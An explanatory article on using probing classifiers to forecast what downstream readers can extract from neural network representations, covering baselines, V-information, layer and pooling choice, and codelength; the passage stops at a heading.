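# Using probes to predict what downstream tasks can extract from learned representations

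## What a probe measures and why it is used before a downstream task

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, stage by stage, before it produces an output. A probe is a small predictor trained on one of those lists to measure how well the list alone predicts a chosen property of the input. Researchers mostly use probes to study what a network has learned, but they can also use them to forecast what a later task will be able to extract from a network before anyone builds the system for that task.

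Suppose a company wants to use a pretrained language network to sort customer messages into complaints about past problems and reports of ongoing ones. The tense of the main verb would help a great deal, so the company wants to know whether a simple classifier could detect tense from the network's representations. It could build the whole system to find out, or it could label some sentences as past or present, train a small classifier on the network's representations of them, and check how well it predicts tense.

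In this example, the network is the encoder. Each of its layers computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the vector (or set of vectors, such as one per word) that a layer computes for an input is a representation of that input. Sorting the messages is the downstream task, and the model that takes the representation as input to do this is the reader, which could be a single linear layer or an entire language model. If the company trains only the reader and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, the encoder is frozen. If it continues training the encoder's weights on the sorted messages, it is fine-tuning the encoder, which changes the representations.

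### The procedure

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) tested sentence encoders for ten properties, including tense, and its experiment shows the steps of probing.

1. Collect inputs with labels for the property. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and had an automatic parser label the main verb as present or past. This gave 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, with equal numbers in each class. No target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences, so the probe could not succeed by learning a list of verbs.
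2. Run every sentence through the encoder and store its representation. Nothing in the encoder changes from here on.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the stored vector. Theirs was a small neural network. Many others use a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates.
4. Score the probe on the held-out sentences, next to some baselines.

Baselines matter a lot when interpreting a probe's accuracy on tense. Always giving the same answer scores 50%. Training a recurrent network to translate English into German added little to the probe's score. The probe got 90.5% with vectors from the trained network, 89.2% with vectors from the same network with random weights, and 89.1% with a plain average of off-the-shelf word vectors. Conneau and colleagues' explanation is that in 95.2% of the test sentences the tense of the main verb is also the most common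 tense in the sentence, so an average over the words reveals it. The tense labels came from a parser. One of the researchers checked 200 of the sentences by hand and found the parser right on 85%, so a score of 90% measures agreement with the parser, including its mistakes.

This is still useful to the company. Tense is easy to extract from the vector, but the expensive encoder barely beats averaged word vectors on tense.

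### Where the method came from

The earliest studies of this kind date from 2015 and concerned vectors for single words. The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image networks. They attached a linear classifier to each of many layers and trained it to predict the image's class, while blocking any influence of the classifiers on the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Fitting a linear classifier in this way is a convex problem, with no false minima to get stuck in, so a bad score is unlikely to be an accident of the probe's training. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. (The probes saw one average per channel, which came to 256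 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last, so some of that fall may be due to the longer vector.)

*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) probed sentence embeddings for the sentence's length, the words it contained, and which of two words came first. It compared averaged word vectors with a recurrent network trained to reproduce its input. The probe got word order right 91% of the time from the recurrent network's 1,000-number vectors and 70% of the time from the averages, even though an average is the same whatever order the words come in. The likely reason is that some words tend to precede others in English, so a probe can often predict the order from the words alone. On word content, the short averages beat the recurrent network by a wide margin. Adi and colleagues used this result to forecast what would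 suit a downstream task, advising readers to consider the simple average if the task needs the identity of the words.

Researchers had already probed many models and properties when Belinkov critically reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers* (2022), but they often used loose words such as "quality" or "readability" for what a good score was supposed to show. Belinkov showed formally that a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the encoder and its training data. He thought absolute claims about the quality of a representation were hard to defend, but that researchers could support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

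### Encoded, extractable, used

Three different claims hide behind the phrase "the network knows the tense".

Information is *encoded* in a representation if some predictor, however complex, could recover it. It is *extractable* if a predictor from a specified probe family (the set of predictors allowed as probes, such as all linear classifiers) can recover it, and it is more extractable if recovering it takes less data and complexity. It is *used* if removing or altering it in the representation would change the model's output in the relevant way.

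A probe measures whether a particular family of classifiers, trained on a given amount of data, can extract a property from a representation. A good score on held-out data shows that the information is there, provided baselines rule out the possibility that the probe is guessing the answer without the representation, as can happen with word order. A bad score shows only that this probe family could not extract the information with this much data. Adi and colleagues wrote that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, then added in brackets "or rather, not encoded in a useful way".

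A representation can encode information that a linear probe extracts poorly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier work, in which researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and used linear probes to read the state of the board from its representations. Probes that had to say whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labelling into the other, so the two hardly differ in what is encoded, even though a linear probe can extract the second much more accurately.

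Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from input to vector, from its use, the step from vector to output. Probing provides evidence only about formation, because training a probe doesn't involve the part of the network that turns the vector into an output. Showing use requires intervening on the vector and observing the effect on the output.

### Why the amount of information cannot rank representations

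It is tempting to ask simply how much information about tense each representation contains and to pick the one with the most. The standard measure for this is mutual information. Before seeing the representation R, an observer is uncertain about the property Z, and the entropy H(Z) expresses that uncertainty in bits; for an even split between past and present it is one bit. After seeing R, some uncertainty H(Z | R) is left. Mutual information is the difference:

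I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

This formula assumes an ideal observer that knows the true probabilities and has unlimited computing power. A real probe can do no better, so its loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends estimating mutual information with the best-performing probe available, however complex.

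They then showed that mutual information is of little help in judging representations. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot add information about anything else. If a photograph leaves it unclear whether there is a lion in the grass, no processing of the pixels will settle it. For an input X, an encoder f and a property Z to be predicted, this means I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X). The raw input always holds at least as much information about Z as any representation of it, so ranking by mutual information would never give a reason to prefer an encoder over the raw input.

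The problem is worse if no two inputs share a representation, because the encoder then has an inverse. Applying that inverse is also a computation, so the inequality holds in the other direction too and the two sides are equal. The vectors from BERT, a widely used pretrained language encoder, would contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two inputs collide. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for transformer language models, which include nearly all current language models. They also found no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and gave an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input text from the hidden activations. Since their result holds from initialisation onwards, a transformer's vectors contain as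 much information as the plain text whether its weights are random or fully trained. This applies to the full sequence of vectors; averaging them into one can lose information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies computing the inverse efficiently as the remaining difficulty.

A representation's usefulness for a downstream task depends on how easily the task can extract the information it needs. The standard illustration is an encrypted message. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes an army that intercepts its opponent's coded messages. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because with unlimited computation the army could break the code. Under RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, the plain text and the coded text determine each other, so both have the same mutual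 information with any label. A text classifier would still get almost nothing from the coded text unless it were decrypted first, even though decryption adds no information in the formal sense.

Much of what an encoder does is make information already in its input easier to extract. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% through the network's random layers, even though those layers cannot have added any information about the digits.

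Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about a word's part of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT's vectors must reveal at least as much as fastText's, because the word itself can be recovered from them. But the estimates were higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the researchers trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. With finite data, the probes could not extract all the information that is guaranteed in theory to be there. The researchers recommend that the field study how easily information can be extracted, rather than how much there is.

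Such measures include the predictor's limits in their definitions. Xu and colleagues proposed V-information, which is how much seeing the representation reduces the prediction loss of a stated probe family. Codelength is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the data instead, and its version of mutual information no longer satisfies the data processing inequality.

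### From a score to a forecast

Suppose the company's probe predicts tense with 90% accuracy. The company can conclude that its message sorter will tell past from present only if it assumes that the probe resembles the reader, that the probing data resemble the task data, that the encoder does not change, and that the reader learns to use the tense information. Any one of these assumptions can fail even if the others hold.

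A mismatch between probe and reader can make the forecast too low or too high. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder by having a second network, the decoder, rebuild each sentence from its vector. A probe on these vectors could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% for averaged word vectors. Yet the decoder had been trained to recover words from such vectors. The researchers suspect that the vectors encode the words in a complex form that their probe could not easily read. If so, a reader as strong as the decoder might do much better than the probe suggests. The forecast is too high when a deep probe succeeds but the company then installs a linear reader that cannot extract the same information.

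It is easy to choose the wrong data for a probe. Sentences from novels, where nearly every verb agrees in tense with the main one, are a poor stand-in for messages like "the parcel came on Tuesday but the app keeps telling me it is on its way". A probe that relied on the majority tense would score well on test sentences from novels but fail on that message. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, point out that the amount of data and the task may also differ between evaluation and deployment. Belinkov noted that hardly anyone had studied how the size and make-up of the probing dataset affect the result.

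The third assumption necessarily holds when the encoder is frozen. Fine-tuning breaks it because training changes the weights, so the encoder no longer produces the vectors that the company probed. Belinkov cites one study in which the features with high probe scores did not match those that mattered when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the same task.

The reader learns whatever lowers its training loss. In SICK, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical entailment, checking for negation words is enough for good accuracy, so a reader trained on it may learn little else, even if the representation contains much more. Something similar may explain a result in Conneau and colleagues' comparison. Encoders trained on translation did better on most of the grammatical probes than encoders trained on entailment (90.3% against 80.7% on whether the subject is singular or plural, for example),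 but the entailment encoders did best on the downstream tasks. Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, only the word-content probe score rose with performance on every downstream task. The entailment encoder scored 87.3% on that probe and the translation encoder 58.3%. The researchers concluded that these tasks, at least for the models of the time, required little beyond the words. Similarly, if the word "refund" is enough to sort most of the company's training messages, a high probe score for tense will not predict much about how well the reader sorts them.

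## Choosing the layer, the pooling and the probe

Before training a probe, a researcher must choose which layer to take the representation from, how to combine the word or image-patch vectors into one, and which family of predictors to allow. A probe meant to predict what a downstream model can extract should resemble that model in all three respects, so these choices depend on what the model will be able to do.

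If the company with the customer messages already plans to put a linear classifier on the average word vector from the last layer, it should train a linear probe on that same vector. If it hasn't chosen a design, it can use probes to compare the options.

### The layer

An intermediate layer often works better than the last one, which most people use because it is what the encoder outputs. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks in classification, clustering and reranking (sorting search results by relevance). On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for transformers and for Mamba, a language model with a different design. Picking the best of several dozen layers slightly inflates its lead by chance, which might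 explain part of a 2% gain but could hardly explain a 16% gain.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining objective, such as predicting the next word. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) lists earlier studies outside language in which middle layers worked better for classification, including studies of networks trained to colour in black-and-white images.

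The best layer also depends on the task. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of three large image encoders with a different reader for each kind of task: a small attention network for classification, a language model for answering questions about images, and standard detection software for locating objects. One of the encoders was DINOv2, which learns from images alone and is reputed to be bad at reading text in images. Its score on that task peaked in the middle of the network and then dropped sharply. The intermediate layers of their own encoder, which learns to match images with captions, rivalled specialised encoders on both language and spatial tasks, but its last layer did very poorly when a language model had to use it to locate a described object. The drop towards the last layer was smaller for tasks that resembled the pretraining.

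Bolya and colleagues also reviewed the changes to their training recipe. Together, the changes raised the best layer's object detection score by almost 10 points, but the last layer's score stopped improving after an early change. Someone who probed only the last layer would have concluded that most of the changes did not improve detection.

Each transformer layer consists of several steps, and a probe can take its input from any of them. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) tracked eight steps per layer in an image transformer. These include two normalisation steps and a feedforward network, which expands each vector to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks it again. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports on more than 144,000 linear probes of vision and language models. Choosing the best combination of layer and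 step improved on the last layer's output much more than choosing the best layer alone.

The same study gives fixed recipes for anyone who doesn't want to test every combination. In language models, the second normalisation step at 60% of the depth recovered 86% of the available gain on average. In vision models, the expanded vector in the last feedforward network recovered only 42%. Probing this expanded vector differs slightly from ordinary linear probing, because the vector is four times as long, which gives the probe four times as many weights, and because the nonlinear function already does part of what a hidden layer would do.

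None of this helps a reader that cannot access those layers. If the company rents its encoder from a service that returns one final vector per message, it should probe that vector. If the reader will combine several layers, the probe should too. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) describes one existing method that learns a weight for each layer and another that uses attention to choose among layers for each input.

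The company should choose the layer on validation messages and measure the final score on fresh ones. The source of the validation data also matters. *Vertical Fusion* (2026) criticizes earlier work on image transformers for selecting layers with data from the target distribution, which people often don't have before deployment. If the company has labelled only sentences from novels, it may pick a layer that suits novels better than messages.

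Comparisons between layers can mislead if the downstream model will have other inputs. In RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, linear probes extract less about a word's part of speech from later layers. Since the word alone usually determines its part of speech, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, checked whether later layers were only making the word's identity harder to extract. They trained one probe on the layer's vector together with the word's context-free vector and another on the context-free vector alone, then subtracted the second score from the first to get a conditional score. The information the layer added beyond the word itself persisted well into the deeper layers. In ELMo, an older encoder with two recurrent layers, the drop from the first layer to the second was 0.04 bits with ordinary probing and 0.02 bits with the conditional score. If the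 company's sorter will also receive the plain words, the conditional score is the better forecast.

### The pooling

Transformers produce a vector for every token, which is a word or part of a word in text and a square patch in an image. Most classifiers take a single vector as input, and combining the token vectors into one is called pooling.

Keeping a single token's vector takes the least computation. Many encoders add a token to every input to serve as a summary. In language models that process text from left to right, the last token is the natural choice because only its vector can depend on the whole text. Another option is to average the vectors of all tokens. This weights every token equally, so if an image transformer cuts a picture into 196 patches and the answer lies in one of them, its vector gets only 1/196 of the weight.

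Attention pooling learns which tokens to favour. In its simplest form, training adjusts one extra vector q, the query. Each token vector xᵢ gets a weight that depends on its dot product with q, and the pooled vector is the weighted average:

wᵢ = exp(q · xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(q · xₖ)

pooled vector = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

The attention weights add up to one. If the query q is zero, the weights are equal and pooling gives the plain mean, so a linear classifier with attention pooling can do everything that a linear classifier on the mean can. Larger attention probes use several queries and apply a learned linear map to the tokens.

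*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared linear and attention-based probes on many frozen image encoders. The table shows some of its accuracies on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The nearest-neighbour column is for a method that classifies an image by copying the labels of the most similar stored images.

| Encoder | What it learned in pretraining | Nearest neighbour | Linear probe | Attention probe |
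|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM, base size | filling in hidden patches | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE, base size | filling in hidden patches | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| DiT, extra large | generating images | 8.3% | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| DINO, base size | producing one vector per image | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| CLIP, large | matching images with captions | 77.2% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2, large | both whole-image and patch objectives | 83.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |

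Attention helps most where pretraining did not train the encoder to gather information about the whole image in one vector. MAE, the masked autoencoder, learns by reconstructing missing patches, which leaves much of the information that identifies an object spread over the patch vectors. DINO already has a good summary vector, and attention adds only half a point. The gain for MAE also shrinks as the model gets bigger, from 17.2 points for the small model to 7.9 for the base and 3.3 for the large.

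Most of the gain from attention probes seems to come from selecting the right patches, rather than from having more weights. For the base-size MAE, plain averaging gave 66.7% accuracy. Adding one learned query, which is just 768 extra numbers, gave 71.7%, and twelve queries with a learned map gave 75.1%. An attention probe with about 200,000 weights, roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe, still reached 70.3%. The queries that contributed most to accuracy were also the ones that concentrated on the object.

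The choice of pooling can reverse the ranking of two encoders. With linear probes, an encoder trained with BYOL beats base-size MAE by 74.3% to 67.7%. With attention probes, MAE is ahead by 75.6% to 75.1%. The BYOL encoder is a much smaller network, so we can't tell from either result which training method is better. A team should go by the linear probes if it plans to put a linear layer on a single vector, and by the attention probes if its downstream model will attend to the patches.

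The reported gains can be large for video too. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites an earlier gain of 17 points in recognising human actions with V-JEPA, a family of video encoders that learn by predicting the representations of missing parts of a clip. It repeats the explanation that nothing in this training encourages the encoder to produce linearly separable vectors. The attention probe it describes ends in a small neural network, so with this kind of probe it's hard to say how much of an improvement comes from the pooling and how much from the nonlinear classifier.

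If a language model will use the representation to answer questions about an image, even a single learned query may be too rigid, because different questions concern different parts of the image. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) instead computes the query from the text of the question, partly to recover which attribute belongs to which object, information that averaging over patches tends to lose.

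### Strong probes or simple probes?

Researchers have argued for years over how powerful the predictor itself should be.

The case for the best-performing probe, as Pimentel and colleagues make it, starts from what a probe's average loss consists of, when the loss is in bits:

probe's loss = H(Z | R) + D

H(Z | R) is the uncertainty left to an ideal observer. D measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Nobody can observe either part of the loss separately. Only a better probe can bring the loss closer to H(Z | R), because it makes D smaller. A researcher who deliberately picks a weak probe adds error to the measurement and may then blame the representation for it.

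Pimentel and colleagues argue that if a probe can predict a property from the vectors, the vectors contain that information, however much the probe had to learn. They therefore reject the distinction that defenders of simple probes often draw between a strong probe finding the property in the representation and "just learning the task". For the same reason they reject selectivity, a measure that favours probes which are bad at memorising. They also point out that "simple" is hard to define. A neural network with one big enough hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range of inputs, so the number of layers is a poor guide to a probe's power.

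These arguments hold if the aim is to estimate how much information a representation contains. Defenders of simple probes instead want to know what a restricted model can extract from it. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that assigns every possible sentence its own whole number. It has the same mutual information as BERT's vectors, but nobody would want to build a message classifier on it. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. If a restricted probe succeeds, a downstream model with the same restrictions can succeed too.

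Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, trained linear probes to detect ten chemical structures, such as benzene rings, in the representations of networks that process molecules as graphs. One network design, GIN, can in theory tell apart more graphs than another, GCN. But the probes averaged 79.9 on GIN and 92.5 on GCN, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A design's theoretical ability to distinguish graphs was a poor guide to what a linear probe could extract from the trained network. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also warn that stronger probes may score well by overfitting to accidental patterns.

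Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may reveal whether information has a structure that later users of the representation can easily exploit, and that many researchers who prefer such probes have had this in mind. A probe that is stronger or simpler than the downstream model distorts the forecast of what that model can extract, so neither strength nor simplicity is an advantage in itself.

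### V-information

Xu and colleagues' V-information makes the choice of probe part of the measurement. The V stands for the probe family. Each probe f in V receives the representation R and returns a probability for every possible value of the property Z. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that its members can reach or approach:

H_V(Z | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[R](Z) ]

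Here E is the average over inputs, and "inf" (infimum) means the lowest value reached or approached. H_V(Z | ∅) is the same quantity for probes that receive no representation and can only learn how common each label is. V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | R)

Xu and colleagues add the technical condition that a probe must be able to ignore its input. This guarantees that V-information is never negative.

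If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, which leads to the advice to use the strongest possible probe. If V contains only linear classifiers, V-information measures how much a linear classifier can learn about the property from the representation. When the property is a number, V-information equals, for a suitable choice of V, the R² of linear regression multiplied by the property's variance.

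Suppose the representation is a pair of fair, independent coin flips (a, b), each 0 or 1, and the label is a XOR b, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The label is 1 half the time, so without the representation its uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing a and b removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the representation and the label is 1 bit.

Now let V be logistic regression, the standard linear classifier. It computes a score

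s(a, b) = c + w₁a + w₂b

and turns it into a probability for label 1, which is above one half if the score is positive and below it if the score is negative. To do well, it needs high scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and low scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But for any weights,

s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

because both sides equal 2c + w₁ + w₂. Call a score's margin the score itself when the label is 1, and minus the score when the label is 0. By this equation the four margins always average to zero. The loss on a case with margin m is log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a curve that bends upwards, so the average loss over the four cases can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. At m = 0 that is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves it. The best logistic regression therefore has a loss of 1 bit, exactly as if it had no representation, and its V-information is 0.

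Even so, a linear threshold can classify three of the four cases correctly. The rule "answer 1 if a + b is above one half" fails only on (1, 1). A classifier can be right 75% of the time and still gain no information here, because logistic regression has to be most confident on the case it gets wrong. With both weights at 1 and the intercept c at −0.5, the three correct scores are half a unit from zero, but the wrong score for (1, 1) is 1.5 units away. The average loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than guessing.

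A small change to the predictive family V can change the V-information. If V consists of linear thresholds that can assign any probability to each side of the line, a threshold on XOR can give label 1 a probability of 0 on one side and two thirds on the other, and the V-information is 0.31 bits. A neural network with two hidden units can compute XOR exactly, so the V-information is the full 1 bit for a family that includes it. The claim that "the representation has no linearly extractable information about the label" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the linear predictor outputs and how it is scored.

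Adding a XOR b to the representation as a third coordinate provides no new information, because a and b already determine it. The mutual information is still 1 bit. But logistic regression can now put all its weight on the new coordinate and bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so its V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

Computation can raise V-information, although it can never raise mutual information. An observer with unlimited computing power gains nothing from having a step computed in advance, because it could compute that step itself. Logistic regression can't compute XOR, so it gains a great deal when XOR is computed beforehand. The layers of an encoder similarly compute features that a linear probe can't compute itself.

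V-information also has a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating it from a finite sample. For typical probe families, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The bound is looser for more complex families, so a very strong probe needs more data to give a reliable score.

The definition of V-information leaves the choice of V open. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the predictor family V for reasons outside the theory, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the information is arranged. In forecasting, the choice depends on what will read the representation downstream. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to comparing two networks through a small trained map between them. It uses V to limit the map's complexity,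 because assuming unlimited complexity would be unrealistic.

### Does the transformer itself favour linear probes?

The design of transformers may be a reason to start with linear probes even when the reader is uncertain. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this design forces transformers to store information in a linearly readable form. Attention carries information from one token to another through linear maps, and the final step multiplies the last vector by a matrix to score every possible next token. According to their theorem, any feature a transformer decodes through such a linear interface must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

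The theorem proves less than it seems to, because its definition of the features already requires that a linear interface can recover them. It can't show that tense, or anything else the company cares about, is one of these features. Transformers also contain nonlinear feedforward networks, which could pick up information that a linear probe would miss.

Their experiment is more useful. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output layer with a small neural network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe trained on the same hidden vectors reached about 20%. In some runs with other random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as ordinary transformers often do on such tasks, and the linear probe worked. This is one toy task, but it shows that a linear probe can badly underestimate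 what a nonlinear reader can extract.

Lee and colleagues caution in their survey that the main earlier proofs that language models represent features linearly apply only to the last layer, yet people cite them to justify linear probes in the middle of the network. They also note that researchers have found features with other shapes, such as circles for the days of the week and spirals for numbers. A linear probe can still work on some curved shapes. For example, a linear classifier can easily tell apart seven points on a circle, because a straight line can separate each point from the other six. A linear probe predicting the day as a number from 1 to 7 would do much worse, because Sunday (7) lies next to Monday (1) on the circle.

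### Matching the probe to the reader

A linear probe is a sensible default if the downstream model that uses the vectors is linear, and a quick first test otherwise. Nearest-neighbour scores measure something different, because the method learns no weights and so can't ignore irrelevant parts of the vector. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed traces of patch position from the vectors of masked image models and found that this barely changed the accuracy of a trained linear classifier, which can learn to disregard them. A search system that only compares distances can't learn to do this, so SimMIM's nearest-neighbour score of 15.1% is a better guide to how its vectors would perform there than its linear-probe score of 51.5%.

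| Planned reader | Probe to use |
|---|---|
| Search or matching by distance between vectors | Nearest neighbours, with the same distance measure and pooling |
| Linear classifier on one vector | Linear probe on the same layer and pooling |
| Small neural network on one vector | Neural network of about the same size |
| Classifier that attends to all tokens | Attention probe on the unpooled tokens |
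| Language model that answers questions about an image | Attention probe whose query depends on the question, or a small language model if affordable |
| Fine-tuned encoder | No frozen probe matches it; use linear and attention probes as rough guides |
| Not yet decided | Several families, from nearest neighbours to a neural network, with all scores reported |

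## Measuring how easily information can be extracted

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed to reach it. Suppose a probe for tense reaches its final accuracy of 90% after 200 labelled sentences with one encoder, but only after 20,000 with another. A researcher who trains both probes on 20,000 sentences will report the same score for both encoders, but a company that can label only a few hundred sentences needs the first one. Accuracy also can't rank representations whose probes all score close to 100%.

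### How quickly accuracy saturates

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, encountered this ceiling while following OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, through its training. For each of 164 Python constructs, such as the for loop, Wilam trained a linear probe on the model's vector at the construct's first token. The probe classified whether the token was being used as part of that construct or appeared in some other role, for example in a comment or as part of a name. Wilam tested the probes on code patterns absent from their training data.

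While the model still had random weights, the median accuracy was 0.653. At the first trained checkpoint, after about 4 billion tokens of text, it was 0.998, and after 2 trillion tokens it was 0.999. Almost all of the rise happened in the first 0.2% of training, so the probes could not track what the model learned later. At each of the three trained checkpoints that Wilam probed, at least 145 of the 164 constructs scored 0.99 or more.

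Wilam also used the probes on a harder contrast, distinguishing "for" in a loop from "for" in a comprehension (a compact way of building a list), but this did not help, because the median was again 0.999 from the first checkpoint on. The vectors were still changing, though. The probe's margin, the distance of held-out examples from its decision boundary, had a median of 13.8 at the first checkpoint, 16.5 at 84 billion tokens and 14.8 at the end. The margin is hard to turn into a forecast because it is in the probe's own units.

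The same thing happens across layers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports linear-probe accuracies for ResNet152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. The probe's accuracy at telling animals from objects stops rising at around layer 124, so it doesn't distinguish the layers after that. Its accuracy at sorting the same images into 300 classes rises until the end of the network. Accuracy levels off later for a harder property, but the company can't choose a harder property if it needs tense.

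Another option is to record when accuracy starts to rise. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) records the first layer at which a probe reaches 60% accuracy and reports a gap of 4,000 training steps between the onsets for two morality datasets. An onset marks when a property first becomes extractable, but it doesn't measure how much data a reader would need to extract it.

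### Codelength

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes the effort of learning. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the representations of all the inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible, and the score is the number of bits she needs, called the codelength. The easier the labels are to predict from the representations, the shorter the codelength.

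If Alice and Bob share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, a good code needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1, so confident mistakes take many more bits. The sum over all labels equals the probe's usual training loss, measured in bits. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe, and sending him one would also take bits.

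The online code, also known as the prequential code, gets round this by letting Bob train the probe himself:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, training procedure and random seed, and divide the dataset into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. With K equally likely classes, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Since they have agreed on every detail, they end up with the same probe.
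4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, each time with all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the whole dataset.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K + Σ over later labels of −log₂ p(label | representation)

where p comes from the probe trained on the blocks before that label.

The researcher can compute the code length without sending anything, by training an ordinary probe on a growing share of the data and adding up its losses on the next portion each time. Voita and Titov's portions end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the dataset, so they train ten probes instead of one. Since a probe always predicts labels that it hasn't trained on, memorising old labels shortens the code only if it helps predict new ones.

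Take 1,000 binary labels and two representations, A and B. All figures in this example are invented.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: cost | B: bits per label | B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no labels | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 201–500 | 200 labels | 0.3 | 90 | 0.7 | 210 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 labels | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 50 |
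| Total | | | 300 | | 455 |

Encoding the labels without a probe would take 1,000 bits, so the compression ratio is 1,000 / 300 = 3.3 for A and 1,000 / 455 = 2.2 for B. The last probe's loss is 0.1 bits per label for both, so comparing only that loss would show no difference between them.

The codelength has two parts. If Bob had started with the final probe, encoding all the labels at 0.1 bits each would have taken 100 bits. The other 200 bits for A and 355 for B come from learning the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this second part as the area between the loss curve and its final level. By that measure, a predictor is simple if it can be learned from few examples, however many weights it has.

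Voita and Titov also tested a second method, the variational code, in which Alice does send the probe. Instead of exact weights, training finds a probability distribution β over the weights, starting from a distribution α that Alice and Bob agreed on in advance:

codelength = KL(β ‖ α) + average over β of the labels' cost

The first term measures how far β has moved from α. If a weight's exact value hardly matters, β can stay close to α for that weight, and sending it takes almost no bits. The method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, so it shows how large a probe the task requires. The two codes gave similar results, but the online code is easier to set up because it uses an ordinary probe.

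Retraining the probe can take a lot of computation on large datasets. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time series model, instead keeps updating a single probe. The probe predicts each new batch, then trains on that batch and some replayed older samples.

### What codelength adds on real data

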